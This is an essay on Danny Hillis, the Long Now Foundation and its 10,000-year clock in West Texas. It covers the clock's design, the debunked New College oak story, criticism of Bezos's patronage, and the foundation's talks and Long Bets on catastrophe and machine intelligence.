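# Danny Hillis and the Long Now Foundation: the 10,000-year clock, long-term responsibility and civilizational risk

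## Why Hillis proposed a 10,000-year clock

Danny Hillis (born 1956) is an American inventor and computer scientist who designed some of the fastest computers of the 1980s and then proposed a mechanical clock that would keep time for 10,000 years. In 1996 he, the writer Stewart Brand and a group of friends founded the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit in San Francisco. It aims to encourage what it calls long-term thinking, which means considering centuries and millennia when making decisions today. Engineers are now installing a full-scale clock inside a mountain in West Texas.

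Thinking on that scale means considering disasters of different sizes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. A civilizational risk is a risk of severe, lasting damage to organised society, whether or not humanity could recover. A war that wrecked every government but left survivors able to rebuild would be a civilizational catastrophe but not an existential one. When Hillis first wrote about the clock, he used the word Singularity, which refers to a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast to foresee. Such a change might or might not be a disaster.

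### A builder of fast machines

Hillis studied artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. In 1981 he proposed a computer for AI that would divide its work among a million simple processors running at once. Most computers of the time used a single processor. In 1983 he co-founded the company Thinking Machines to build such computers. Its Connection Machine, the subject of his doctoral thesis, had about 64,000 processors.

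The clock dates from the years after Hillis stopped running the company. In *The 10,000-year clock*, a recollection filmed in 2016, he describes sitting in a tower above a vineyard, where he finally had time to write down an idea that had been at the back of his mind. Disney, his next employer, let him use its machine shops to make the first parts. Accounts of when he first had the idea range from 1986 to the early 1990s.

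Hillis's motives for proposing the clock were rather personal. In an interview with Axel for the art journal *e-flux*, he says that new technology gives people a very short and immediate sense of time, and that he wanted "an excuse to think longer term". He found that his friends wanted one too.

### The argument of the 1995 essay

Hillis (1995) publicly proposed the clock in *The Millennium Clock*, a short essay for *Wired*. He begins by observing that when he was a child in the 1960s, the year 2000 seemed far away. Thirty years later, people still treated it as the edge of the future, so the future had been shrinking by one year every year. Hillis complained that people considered 2005 too far off to plan for and 2030 too far off even to think about.

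Hillis thought the three zeros in the year 2000 made a convenient barrier between the present and whatever followed. He also thought that something big was coming. Graphs of population, carbon dioxide, internet addresses and computer memory per dollar seemed to him to shoot up towards an asymptote just after the turn of the century. He called this the Singularity: "The end of everything we know."

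This is loose mathematics. A quantity that grows exponentially, x(t) = x₀eʳᵗ, is finite at every date, and the point where its curve seems to turn vertical depends on how the axes are drawn. Only faster growth, such as x(t) = C/(T − t), reaches infinity at a definite time T, and no population or memory chip can keep growing that way until T. But Hillis was describing a mood more than making a forecast, and the mood matters to his argument because planning looks pointless if everything is about to change. That obstacle to long-term thinking never depended only on 2000 being a round number, so it remained after the year had passed.

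Hillis contrasts short-term thinking with the planning behind the dining hall at New College, Oxford. As he tells it, nineteenth-century carpenters replaced the hall's oak beams with wood from trees that the builder had planted in 1386 for that purpose. He asks whether the carpenters planted new trees themselves.

Hillis proposed a clock that would tick once a year, advance its century hand once every hundred years, and send out a cuckoo every millennium for 10,000 years. He chose that span because it is roughly the length of the history of human technology. Some friends suspected a midlife crisis, or asked why he couldn't just write a computer program. Others took up the idea and adapted it to their own interests. Engineers worried about the power source and entrepreneurs about the finances, while the musician Peter Gabriel wanted a living clock that counted seasons with flowers and years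 with sequoias and bristlecone pines. Hillis called the clock a Rorschach test. That is part of its charm, but also a weakness, because people who project their existing concerns onto the clock may come away with those concerns unchanged.

Hillis worried more about people than about corrosion or power supply. People scrap objects that become unimportant to them, he reasoned, and sooner or later destroy those important enough to become symbols. The objects that last are either large and made of worthless material, like Stonehenge, or lost, like the Dead Sea Scrolls. He gave the scrolls at most two more centuries now that they are in a museum. He therefore wanted to copy the clock and hide it. The magician Teller suggested making a convincing documentary about building and hiding a clock, without building one. Hillis partly agreed, writing that the only clocks that have really lasted have done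 so in books, drawings and stories. His examples were Su Sung's water clock, from medieval China, and the giant hourglass of Uqbar, an imaginary country in a story by Jorge Luis Borges.

The claim about people is too strong. New College hall, Hillis's own example, is still in use after six centuries because generations of people thought it important and kept repairing it. Hillis writes both that the clock must be safe from people and that it will need people to look after it, and he does not choose between the two ideas.

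Hillis described the idea to Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine, at a dinner shortly before Salk died. Hillis expected encouragement, but Salk told him, "Think about what problem you are trying to solve." Hillis had thought of the clock as an answer, though he was not sure to what. After hearing about the shrinking future and the oaks, Salk concluded that Hillis wanted to preserve something of himself and advised him to think carefully about what it was. Hillis replied at the end of his essay, "I cannot imagine the future, but I care about it." He hoped the clock would explain this to people in the future.

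Hillis told Salk that he wished to preserve an attitude, but he did not really answer him about the problem. If the problem is that people plan too little ahead, it matters whether those who hear about the clock then plan further ahead, and nothing in the essay addresses that.

### What happened to the oaks

The essay relies heavily on the oak story because it is the only evidence given that anyone has ever behaved as Hillis hopes people will, but most of the story is untrue.

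Brand had told the story before him, in the book *How Buildings Learn* (1994). Atlas Obscura's *Oak Beams, New College Oxford* reproduces a fuller version that goes back to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In it, an entomologist finds beetles in the beams. The fellows despair of finding oaks large enough to replace them and send for the college forester. He replies that he had been wondering when they would ask, because for five hundred years each forester had told the next to leave certain oaks for the hall.

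The college's archivist gave a plainer account, which Muffett's *The beams in the roof of New College, Oxford* copied from a college web page that has since disappeared. In 1859 the students told the fellows that the hall roof needed repair. In 1862 the senior fellow, on the annual inspection of college property, visited woods at Akeley and Great Horwood in Buckinghamshire and had the largest oaks felled for new beams. The college had acquired those woods in 1441, fifty-five years after the supposed planting. Nobody had set the trees aside for the hall. As was standard practice, the foresters grew oaks among hazel and ash, cut the hazel and ash back every twenty to twenty-five years for poles, and left the oaks for 150 years or more until they were big enough for heavy construction.

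The building's history is even stronger evidence against the legend. According to British History Online's *New College*, the college demolished the medieval roof in 1786 and put up a new one behind a plaster ceiling. The architect Sir Gilbert Scott replaced that roof in 1865 with an imitation of the original, so the Victorian carpenters had no fourteenth-century beams to replace. Atlas Obscura adds that the 1786 roof was made of pitch pine, apparently because the college could not get large oak. The college therefore had no grove ready when the founder's roof needed replacing after four hundred years.

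People at the foundation have differed in how far they concede that the story may be untrue. Rose (2008), in *The oak beams*, noted that the college denied it but wrote that Brand had "chased it all down and verified it", without saying how. Atlas Obscura's article, which the foundation helped to produce, says the tale may be apocryphal and draws its lesson from the forester's steady management. David Cameron also used the legend in a speech to a Conservative Party conference to illustrate long-term planning, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, although the college's archivist had called it a myth in 2008.

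Even after the correction, it remains true that an institution kept its woods for more than four centuries, had them inspected every year, and let slow-growing trees grow among faster ones. As a result, it had timber when an unforeseen need arose. This history suits Hillis better than the legend does, since he says he cannot imagine the future. A grove reserved for one roof is useful only if a single prediction comes true, while a mixed wood can supply timber for roofs, ships or uses no forester has thought of.

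It is weaker evidence about ethics, however. Timber was an asset, and a forester who left an oak standing may have been thinking of the college's income rather than posterity. The pine roof of 1786 also suggests that the system was unreliable.

### Responsibility without prediction

The end of the 1995 essay compresses a moral argument into a few lines. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Each person belongs to a story that began long before they can remember and will continue long after anyone remembers them.
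2. The present is a time of important change.
3. People alive now can affect how that change turns out.
4. They therefore owe it care, and have a responsibility to help it come out well, even though they cannot predict it.

Hillis does not state the claim about influence, but his argument needs it, because nobody is responsible for what they cannot affect. Belonging to a story seems to matter less to the argument than he supposes. The heir to a blood feud also belongs to a long story, but has no duty to continue the feud. The duty comes from the more ordinary principle that people should not neglect those their actions will affect, and the story helps them feel the force of that principle.

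Not knowing the future does not generally cancel the duty. Parents cannot predict a child's career, but they still owe the child health and schooling because those are useful in almost any life. The same reasoning applies to the mixed wood. It does not help with choices that would be good in some futures and terrible in others, such as whether to speed up or hold back a dangerous technology. For such choices, the essay offers only the wish that things go well.

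A larger gap in Hillis's argument is that he assumes humanity's story will continue. If existential risk is serious, that assumption is in doubt, and securing humanity's survival might take priority over any amount of planting for future generations. Longtermism, the ethical view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, leads many of its supporters to that conclusion. Hillis asks only that people care about the future and does not rank the tasks involved.

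In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* (February 2024), Hillis added that people are getting better over the millennia because they keep widening their circle of empathy, and that a longer view gives a person more leverage over what happens.

Hillis admits that the belief in progress is controversial, and he offers little evidence for it. There is some evidence, such as the fact that slavery was a normal legal institution in much of the ancient world and is now illegal almost everywhere. But every generation judges the past by its own standards, so any drift in values would look like improvement to the people living after it. Hillis says the upward bend is easier to see from further away, which is true of any trend, but distance also hides deep reversals. The twentieth century, for example, produced two world wars as well as a universal declaration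 of human rights. Even if the average trend is upward, it is poor protection against existential risk, because a species can grow kinder for thousands of years and still acquire the means to destroy itself in a single use.

The leverage of an act depends on how long its effect lasts. If the effect fades by one per cent a year, 37 per cent of it remains after a century and about 0.004 per cent after a thousand years. Looking further ahead therefore adds almost nothing for most acts, but it adds a great deal for the few whose effects do not fade. Preventing extinction is the clearest example, so it is the strongest case for Hillis's claim, although he does not discuss it.

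The direction of an act's effect matters as well. If an act has a chance p of doing good worth V and otherwise does equal harm, its expected value is (2p − 1)V, which is zero at p = ½ however large V is. In the interview by Axel and Hillis, Hillis says that people constantly ask whether they are doing good or bad and are "always getting the answers wrong". Taken literally, that would make it dangerous to have great influence. He was probably exaggerating, and he adds that seeing the possibilities helps people judge where they are heading.

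His example in the same interview is radioactive waste. Work on the clock persuaded him that it should be stored safely but within reach, because people thousands of years from now will find it valuable. But the same long view could lead someone else to bury it beyond anyone's reach, in case those people no longer know what it is.

### Hope drawn from failed tyrants

In April 2026 Hillis made his latest appeal to history, on a shorter timescale, in *The Rise & Fall Of ‘Petty Tyrants’*, which he addressed to friends who were depressed about politics. He defines petty tyrants as rulers who care more about personal victories than national priorities and who undermine the democracy that could have removed them. He argues that they cause their own fall and leave few lasting changes to government.

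His three cases are Napoleon III of France, Benito Mussolini of Italy and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, and he proposes denial of reality as the mechanism. A vain leader cannot bear to admit a setback, so he blames subordinates and replaces anyone who brings bad news with flatterers. He also weakens the institutions that gather facts. Insiders learn to exploit his vanity, and corruption spreads. Eventually he acts on his false picture of reality and causes a disaster too big to hide, and his supporters desert him.

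Napoleon III dismissed warnings that France was not ready for war in 1870, and surrendered to Prussia at Sedan. Mussolini invaded Greece in late October 1940 with troops in summer uniforms, although his chief of staff thought the invasion needed twice as many divisions and three more months. Under Marcos, the central bank published an overly optimistic index and kept the accurate one secret, and Marcos projected growth of 5 per cent while the economy shrank by 7 per cent.

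Hillis pairs each of them with a leader who faced similar troubles and wanted to know the facts. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian who unified Germany, ran several intelligence networks and distrusted politically slanted reports. Franklin Roosevelt kept independent reporting channels and sent his wife Eleanor to see breadlines and coal mines that he could not visit. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, made ministries write post-mortems on their own failures. German social insurance and American deposit insurance have outlived their founders, and Hillis thinks this is because they were designed for real conditions.

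Hillis's six cases can illustrate this pattern but cannot establish it, because he picked tyrants who fell. To find out whether denial brings leaders down, a historian would have to choose leaders who were in denial, then count how many fell and how soon. Mao Zedong would be one of them. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported imaginary harvests and tens of millions of people starved, yet Mao was still chairman of the Communist Party when he died in 1976. Hillis could reply that Mao was no petty tyrant, but then he needs a definition of "petty" that doesn't depend on whether the tyrant fell. His own three tyrants also lasted a long time, each holding power for about twenty years.

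Some details in the essay blur the contrast. Bismarck provoked the war of 1870 by editing a diplomatic telegram until it read as an insult. Roosevelt concealed how severe his disability was. Hillis treats this lightly, but he counts Napoleon III's hidden illness as part of a false front. Lee suppressed the press and jailed critics. Bismarck, Roosevelt and Lee had accurate information inside their governments, but they still deceived or silenced people outside. The tyrants also had more lasting effects than the essay's general claim allows. Hillis concedes that Philippine democracy has still not fully recovered, and in 2022 Filipinos elected Marcos's son president.

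The narrower claim that leaders who punish bad news make worse decisions, and that some of those decisions ruin them, is believable. Hillis does not think a tyrant's fall is automatic, either. He wants the opposition to unite around preserving democracy, expose failures and avoid contempt for the tyrant's supporters, and he says it is much easier to stop a tyrant's rise than to hasten the fall. But the correction he counts on comes through disaster. France, Italy and the Philippines survived their disasters, but relying on this kind of correction to protect civilization means accepting great harm, and it offers no protection against extinction.

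### The founding of the Long Now Foundation

In the 2026 essay, institutions are what last, and Brand had said the clock would need one. Brand was known for the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas popular in the American counterculture. The 1995 essay describes him as a friend who is starting to think about an organisation to take care of the clock. Hillis recalls that he had naively meant to build it as a personal project until Brand pointed out that it was too big for that.

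According to the Long Now Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock*, Hillis described the idea in an email to friends and then in *Wired*. In 1996 some of those friends, led by Brand, incorporated a non-profit devoted to long-term thinking and responsibility, and became its first board. One of them, the futurist Peter Schwartz, proposed the 10,000-year time frame because humans have had a stable climate and continuous technological progress for about that long. Hillis's essay already included the figure, so Schwartz was presumably setting the foundation's scope, not the clock's lifespan.

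The name came from the musician Brian Eno, who used "the long now" to mean treating the present as a span of thousands of years. The foundation takes it to cover the last 10,000 years and the next 10,000. The foundation says it got its name at a design meeting in 1997, but Eno had already named the device the Clock of the Long Now by the time Hillis wrote about it in 1995.

The foundation also writes years with five digits, giving its founding year as 01996. The extra zero is there because computers that store years in four digits cannot store the year 10,000 correctly. It also partly answers Hillis's complaint about the calendar, because 02000 looks like an early date.

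## The clock in West Texas: how it works and what it is for

In 1995 Hillis wrote that the clock must be safe from people but would also need them. The clock in Texas resolves this conflict by keeping time on its own but displaying it only when a visitor winds the clock.

The machinery hangs in a vertical shaft about 500 feet (150 metres) high inside a desert mountain. It is entirely mechanical, with parts of stainless steel, titanium, ceramics, quartz and sapphire. It is also a digital computer, in the sense that its parts count in whole steps, though it is far slower than the other computers Hillis has designed.

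### How it keeps time

*Time in the 10,000-Year Clock* (Hillis, Seaman and colleagues, 2011) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. The difference between day and night temperatures on the mountain winds a weight that drives a pendulum. Hillis says the clock stores enough energy to keep going for a few decades if an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption disrupts the daily cycle.

Each full swing of the pendulum takes ten seconds. After thirty swings the clock advances by one tick, which is five minutes. The designers chose a coarse tick mainly because the clock has to cope with decades without sun. They want the pendulum to gain or lose less than 0.8 seconds a day, or about one tick a year. If it erred by that much in the same direction every day, the clock would be about 34 days out after 10,000 years.

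The clock checks itself against the sun, but the time from one solar noon to the next is not exactly 24 hours. Over a year, solar noon drifts ahead of and behind noon on a steady clock, over a range of about half an hour. The clock allows for this with a cam, a rotating piece of metal whose shape encodes the correction for each part of the year and how that correction will change over 10,000 years.

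At noon a beam of sunlight heats a sealed chamber of air, and the rising pressure drives a piston. If the clock reads noon to within one five-minute tick, nothing changes. Otherwise the clock adds or subtracts one tick. It can make only one correction a day, so removing an hour's error takes twelve sunny days. If the clock is fast, the shaft that drives the displays pauses until the time catches up, so the displays never run backwards.

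The sunbeam can show that it is noon but not which day it is, so it can fully correct the clock only while the error is under twelve hours. At one tick a year, the error takes 144 years to get that large, which fits the paper's claim that the clock could recover after more than a century of overcast skies. After several centuries without sun, the calendar might be wrong by some days, but the sunbeam would still correct the time of day.

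In the 2011 design, a moving prism follows the height of the noon sun through the seasons and directs its light down the shaft, so the clock can correct its time on any sunny day. Hillis now says the correction happens around the summer solstice, when the noon sun in West Texas is only about eight degrees from vertical. The team may have simplified the design. Either version could meet the paper's requirement that the clock detect noon at least once a year, but the solstice version, with only a few chances each June, would take far longer to recover from a large error.

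### Why a perfect pendulum would not be enough

The Earth is itself an imperfect clock. Tides slow its rotation, and the paper puts the lengthening of the day at about 1.8 milliseconds per century. Suppose someone sets a perfect clock to the length of today's day and leaves it. After τ centuries, each day is 0.0018τ seconds longer than the clock assumes. A century has 36,525 days, so the total error after t centuries is

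∫₀ᵗ 0.0018τ × 36,525 dτ ≈ 33t² seconds.

That is 33 seconds after one century, about 55 minutes after ten, and roughly 330,000 seconds after a hundred, which puts the clock 3.8 days ahead of the sun. Hillis and colleagues also get 3.8 days, but earlier in the paper they give 200,000 seconds (2.3 days), which does not match the rate they use.

Engineers have cut a correction for the Earth's predicted slowing into a cam, but the clock still needs the sun because the rate of slowing may change. An ice age would move water towards the poles and shorten the day, as a skater spins faster by pulling in their arms, and melting ice would lengthen it. The paper estimates the uncertainty in the average day at ten parts per million. Over 3.65 million days, that is plus or minus 37 days, about ten times the drift that the designers can predict.

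The 2011 design allows for uncertainty about the noon sun's position. Twelve times a year, the prism scans back and forth across the range where the sun might be, and this range widens over the centuries.

This is probably the project's best illustration of how to care about a future one cannot imagine. The designers made the best forecast they could, admitted how wrong it might be, and built in a way to correct it. But the method works because the sun supplies a reliable standard and because a wrong clock can be reset. People planning for civilization have no such standard, and nobody could correct an error that led to extinction.

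### What visitors do

The clock needs little energy to keep time but much more to move its large displays and ring its bells, and visitors have to supply most of that energy. When a visitor arrives, the dial shows the date and time of the previous visit. As the visitor winds, the sun, moon and stars on the dial move forward until they reach the present, when the winding stops. This may take a few minutes or many hours, depending on how long ago the last visitor came. The clock also shows the calendar date with a five-digit year, and mechanical models called orreries show the positions of the planets.

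Hillis first planned a dial that always showed the current time. He told the podcaster Ferriss, in *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)*, that he then asked himself why anyone should care about a clock that did not respond to them. He credits Disney for this thinking, since designers there plan a theme park as a story that people walk through. He also learned from Disney that people want souvenirs, so visitors will be able to lay paper over the date display and make a rubbing of the date of their visit.

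Brian Eno composed the system that generates the chimes' melodies. According to GeekWire, the chimes play ten notes in a different order each day. Ten notes can be played in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, enough for 9,935 years of daily ringing. If nobody visits for a long time, enough surplus energy can build up to ring the chimes without a visitor.

Visitors can also adjust the display of the Moon's phase to match the sky, because it is very sensitive to changes in the Earth's rotation. The clock records each adjustment, and over thousands of years these records would form a history of how that rotation has slowed.

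The designers intend the clock to run for up to 10,000 years unattended, so its ticking would not be evidence that anyone was still alive. If humanity died out, the dial would keep showing the date of the last visit.

### Building something that people will leave alone

Hillis first worried about the clock's mechanics and materials, but he told Ferriss he later concluded that what people think of it will determine how long it lasts. The design protects the clock from people partly by making it hard to reach. Visitors will have to cross rough desert, climb a cliff on chain ladders and find a small hole at the back of a cave. Beyond it are two doors, and the second will not open until the first has closed. Hillis says things mostly survive on the margins, and he wants pilgrims more than tourists. In his interview with Axel, he calls the clock an "anti-monument" because it is hidden and deliberately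 difficult to photograph.

The machinery has no lubrication, so no caretaker can oil it wrongly, and it has no maintenance schedule. Its working parts are visible and designed to be understood by looking at them, so someone who finds the clock broken should be able to mend it, even if nobody can read English by then. Hillis expects the caretaker's main job to be preventing vandalism.

The materials fit less well with Hillis's earlier view that lasting objects are either lost or made of something worthless. Under the foundation's early design principles, the clock was to contain no valuable materials that might attract looters, and people with Bronze Age tools should be able to keep it working. But no Bronze Age workshop could replace a titanium part or a giant quartz lens. By 2019, with roughly half the clock installed, the mountain held about sixty tons of machinery, enough good metal that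 very poor people might climb up to loot it.

Hillis says the team ran mechanisms through 10,000 years' worth of cycles. This is feasible for many parts, since one that moves once a day will move 3.65 million times, and a test rig moving it once a second would finish in six weeks. But the rig cannot speed up 10,000 years of dust, damp and shifting rock, so these tests are better evidence of how parts wear than of whether the clock will survive.

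### Who paid for it and who will look after it

The Texas clock is the third large project in the series. The investor Jacqui Safra paid for the first, an eight-foot prototype that began running on New Year's Eve 1999 and is now in London's Science Museum. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, funded the second, a pair of identical orreries, and gave one to the foundation, which displays it in San Francisco.

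Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, funded the full-scale clock and provided the mountain. The Long Now Foundation says he has also helped design the experience of visiting the clock. Hillis originally thought of the Texas clock as practice for a final one on land the foundation had bought in Nevada. But digging into a remote mountain was so difficult, and even a practice clock needed such good materials, that the Texas clock became the final one. Hillis still expects the foundation to put something else on the Nevada site.

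Fortune (2018) called it a $42 million clock, and many other accounts repeat that figure, which dates from 2011, when Bezos announced his contribution. In February 2024 Hillis said that the clock had cost much more than he first guessed, that the underground space had cost even more than the clock, and that nobody yet knew the final total. One unplanned expense was a robot that climbed the shaft, cutting a spiral staircase into the rock with a diamond saw.

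Hillis also said that the foundation had never spent its own funds on building the clocks. It has not taken on owning or maintaining this one, which would require different skills and more money than it has. The Texas clock has a private landowner and a foundation that tells its story, but Hillis named no permanent caretaker. That is a surprising gap in a project about long-term responsibility, given that the hall at New College had a college to look after it.

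The expected completion date has also moved. In December 2018 Alexander Rose, then the foundation's executive director, spoke of about another year of installation and a year of commissioning before visitors came, although a spokesman told GeekWire that the foundation had never set a date. In 2024 Hillis expected the clock to be fully operational "in the next few years", but arrangements for visits were still undecided. As of March 2026, the foundation's *10,000-year clock* page, which lists its articles on the clock, included no announcement that it was finished or open.

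### A symbol for the future

Hillis admits that the clock is mainly a work of imagination. He argues that people think about the past when they see a picture of the pyramids, but have no comparable symbol for the future. Unlike science fiction, which describes particular futures, the clock leaves the future open. He hopes it will do for future generations what the photograph of the whole Earth from space did for the idea of a shared home.

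It is hard to say how much the photograph of the whole Earth achieved, though the comparison with the clock is attractive. Colour pictures of the whole Earth appeared in the late 1960s, shortly before the first Earth Day in 1970, but the environmental movement was already under way. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a national issue in the United States in 1962. The pictures were free to copy and showed people something real that they had never seen. The clock is hard to photograph and gives no information about the future, so its influence has to come from its story.

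Michael Chabon makes the best case for that story in *The Omega Glory*, a January 2006 essay in *Details*. He thinks the clock might achieve its purpose even if nobody builds it. As a child he constantly heard hopeful and frightening versions of the future, but he noticed that he had since stopped thinking about it. His eight-year-old son assumed that the world would end, probably through global warming, and saw some justice in human extinction. When Chabon described the clock, the boy asked whether there would really be people in 10,000 years, and Chabon said yes, although he did not know.

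For Chabon, having children is a bet that people will still be there when the clock runs down, and parents who have made the bet must do everything they can to win it. This is a doubtful description of what parents believe, since many people have had children while expecting the world to end soon, and most parents are probably thinking about decades. The obligation is more convincing, because a parent who wants a child to have a good life has a reason to oppose whatever would end everyone's life, whether or not the parent thinks survival is likely. The clock could be useful to a child like Chabon's son, who had learned about pandemics and nuclear war but not that anyone might prevent them.

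### The billionaire's clock

Critics mostly object to Bezos, the clock's patron. In *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, the environmental humanities scholar Michelle Bastian (2024) calls the project "chronowashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because a display of concern about time distracts people from harm the sponsor is causing. In her view, Bezos's real influence on how people experience time is the "Clock of Amazon": one-click ordering, fast-paced warehouse work on insecure contracts, and storage fees that make it cheaper for sellers to have unsold goods destroyed. She calculates that an Amazon delivery driver would have to work full time for at least 1,346 years to earn $42 million, which implies a wage of about $15 an hour.

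The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti had already answered some of this criticism in *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*. He points out that *The Smurfs 2* cost $105 million, and that people still find cathedrals and pyramids inspiring even though privileged people commissioned them. Bastian replies that treating $42 million as a minor sum shows how far billionaires have distorted everyone's sense of scale.

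Ialenti's comparison shows only that people also spend money on worse things. But Bastian's claim about distraction needs evidence too, and the published reaction to the clock suggests the opposite. Since the project moved to Texas, writers have repeatedly used it to criticise Amazon and Bezos. Her argument about credibility is stronger. She says the foundation should at least speak out about its patron's short-term practices, and it is hard to see why an organisation devoted to long-term responsibility would exempt him.

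Members of the foundation gave Ialenti a different answer while camping on the Nevada site. They described the clock as a piece of theatre, or a mirror for each generation, and said it was working when it provoked critics to think about inheritance and privilege. This answer is too convenient. If admiration and contempt both count as success, the clock can fail only by meeting indifference, and any other expensive provocation could succeed by the same standard.

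In a 2018 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Graeme Forbes objected to the timescale, worrying that long-term thinking may remove people from the contexts in which things matter to them, such as their life plans and their society. He is surely right that 10,000 years is too long for most decisions. But some decisions, such as what to do with nuclear waste, do have effects on that scale, and taking a shorter view of them leaves out people they will affect.

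### Does it change what anyone does?

When asked what difference the clock had made, Hillis said people often told him it had made them think seriously about 10,000 years for the first time. Children's books have begun to mention it, and other people are designing their own clocks. This is evidence that the clock gets people talking, but he gives no example of someone who then voted, saved, built or gave differently. The clearest change he reports is in himself. Global warming was abstract to him until he had to allow for melting icecaps in the design. But he worked on the clock for decades, so it may not have the same effect on most people, who will spend only a few minutes reading about it.

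In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), the psychologists Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber tested a related prompt by asking some participants to write a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. These participants then donated more to an environmental charity than a comparison group did, and expressed stronger intentions to protect the environment and stronger belief in climate change.

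This gives Hillis some support, but the experiment is far from a test of the clock. The participants thought about their own reputations and then had an immediate chance to give. Someone who hears about the clock thinks about strangers hundreds of generations away, and usually has nothing in particular to do about it. The essay task is closer to Salk's question about what Hillis wanted to preserve of himself. Other laboratories have also failed to replicate many psychological results based on brief prompts. To test the clock, researchers would need to tell some people about it and others about an equally impressive machine with no message about the future, then compare what the two groups did months later.

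Some people already plan on this scale without a symbol to encourage them. Ialenti spent 32 months in Finland studying specialists who were preparing to bury nuclear waste about 1,500 feet underground. They forecast glaciations, earthquakes and population changes over tens and sometimes hundreds of thousands of years, because Finland's nuclear regulator requires evidence that a repository will remain safe over such periods.

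## The foundation's talks and bets on catastrophe and machine intelligence

The Long Now Foundation reaches many more people through its public talks than will ever climb to the clock. Stewart Brand launched the talks in San Francisco in 2003, with Brian Eno as the first speaker. The foundation has hosted more than 400 speakers since then, according to its notice for Heggli, Keats and Csank's *Art & Science at the Nevada Bristlecone Preserve* (2026), an evening about ancient pines on its land in Nevada. In an early talk on machine intelligence, *The Singularity*, the novelist Bruce Sterling (2004) treated runaway technological change as a real threat, but also as a fantasy that deserved ridicule.

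### Vinge on a future without the Singularity

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the idea of the Singularity, still thought it the most likely outcome of the next few decades. But *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge, 2007) considers what might happen without it. Vinge reasoned that long-term thinking is impractical if the Singularity comes, because nobody can picture what lies beyond it, but that planning more than fifty years ahead could be very useful if it doesn't.

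Vinge called that case the Age of Failed Dreams. In it, software fails to keep up with hardware, and billion-dollar projects collapse. Demand for faster chips falls because nobody can exploit them, so research slows and strong AI never arrives. He described three futures that might follow. In the worst, environmental stress pushes states back into a nuclear stand-off, and one "bad afternoon" of war starts a slow decline to extinction. In the best, population settles at about three billion, education spreads, and long-lived people take a personal interest in the coming centuries. He thought it more plausible that civilization would fall and recover repeatedly. Archaeologists would be the heroes of that future because they could dig up lost tools and old software.

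In his notes for the talk, Vinge admits that people know almost nothing about such cycles, except that the worst could kill everyone. Doctors learned about the risks of diet and exercise by following thousands of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, but humanity has only one history to learn from. Vinge therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, as insurance and because they would eventually provide separate histories to compare.

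Vinge's premise about software has aged badly, since AI models now write a great deal of it. His advice on planning also overlooks that people who cannot imagine the world after a Singularity may still influence which kind they get, for instance by how carefully they build the machines. He wasn't very worried, because he expected AIs to keep humans as a backup that works without a network. When his host asked how long the machines would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them, Vinge joked, "About four hours." But a backup needs only a small population, so even the hopeful part of his answer is not very comforting.

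### Rees on the prospects for humanity

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, was gloomier about the near future. He put civilization's chances of getting through this century intact at about 50-50, according to the description of *Life's Future in the Cosmos* (Rees, 2010). He later returned to the foundation and argued that the greatest danger to civilization comes from civilization itself, which now operates on a planetary scale (Rees, 2019). In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, he adds that this is the first of the Earth's 45 million centuries in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere.

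Even odds that civilization survives don't imply even odds for the species, which could outlive a collapse. This distinction matters to an argument between Rees and Vinge about space. Vinge's notes list Rees among the eminent people who favoured settlements beyond Earth. But in 2019 Rees called it "a dangerous delusion" to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems, according to Long Now's *Seminar Highlight Martin Rees on Space Exploration*. The two views are compatible, because a colony of a few thousand people might save humanity from extinction but would do nothing for the billions left behind. It might not save the species from a hostile machine intelligence that could follow the colonists.

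Rees also links the foundation to academic research on these dangers, as he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre publicised his lecture in *Lord Martin Rees Long Now Foundation* (2019).

### A gentler talk about AI

The artist K Allado-McDowell spoke in February 2025 about what they call neural media, creative forms that use artificial neural networks. *On Neural Media* (Allado-McDowell, 2025) began with a 2015 image in which a squirrel flows into a dog and then a slug. Image models have since flooded the internet with what the foundation's summary calls slop. Allado-McDowell closed by using the Greek word *pharmakon*, which could mean both a poison and a cure, to argue that media that look dangerous may also help people understand themselves, the planet and the other intelligences on it.

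This is a reasonable hope, but a drug's effect depends on the dose, which the comparison leaves out. Other recent speakers have been similarly hopeful. Kim Carson (2025), in *Inspired by Intelligence*, argued that AI should bring out people's creativity rather than make people unnecessary. For October 2026, Long Now announced a conversation between the broadcaster Baratunde Thurston and Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas about interdependence as the governing principle of nature and intelligence. As the foundation describes them, these talks are more about how people might live with AI than whether they will survive it.

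### How Long Bets works

Speakers at the foundation's talks lose nothing if they are wrong. In 2002 Brand and Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, started a register of public wagers to discourage loose talk about the future, according to the magazine's *Long Bets* (2002). A predictor pays $50 to publish a prediction under their real name, with an argument and an end date at least two years away. Anyone may challenge it. If the two agree on terms, each pays the foundation at least $200 up front, and the money eventually goes to the winner's chosen charity.

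Long Bets permits only even odds and a plain win or loss, to force bettors to word their predictions clearly. The foundation decides the result only if the bettors cannot agree or one has died. It keeps half the investment growth on the stakes, which reduces what the charity gets, as Gwern points out in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

The register's even odds suit disagreements about what will probably happen, but they are a serious limitation for anyone worried about catastrophe, because much of the concern about existential risk is about unlikely events. Someone who thinks a disaster has a one-in-six chance of happening, which is alarmingly high, would still expect to lose two-thirds of the stake by betting on it. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

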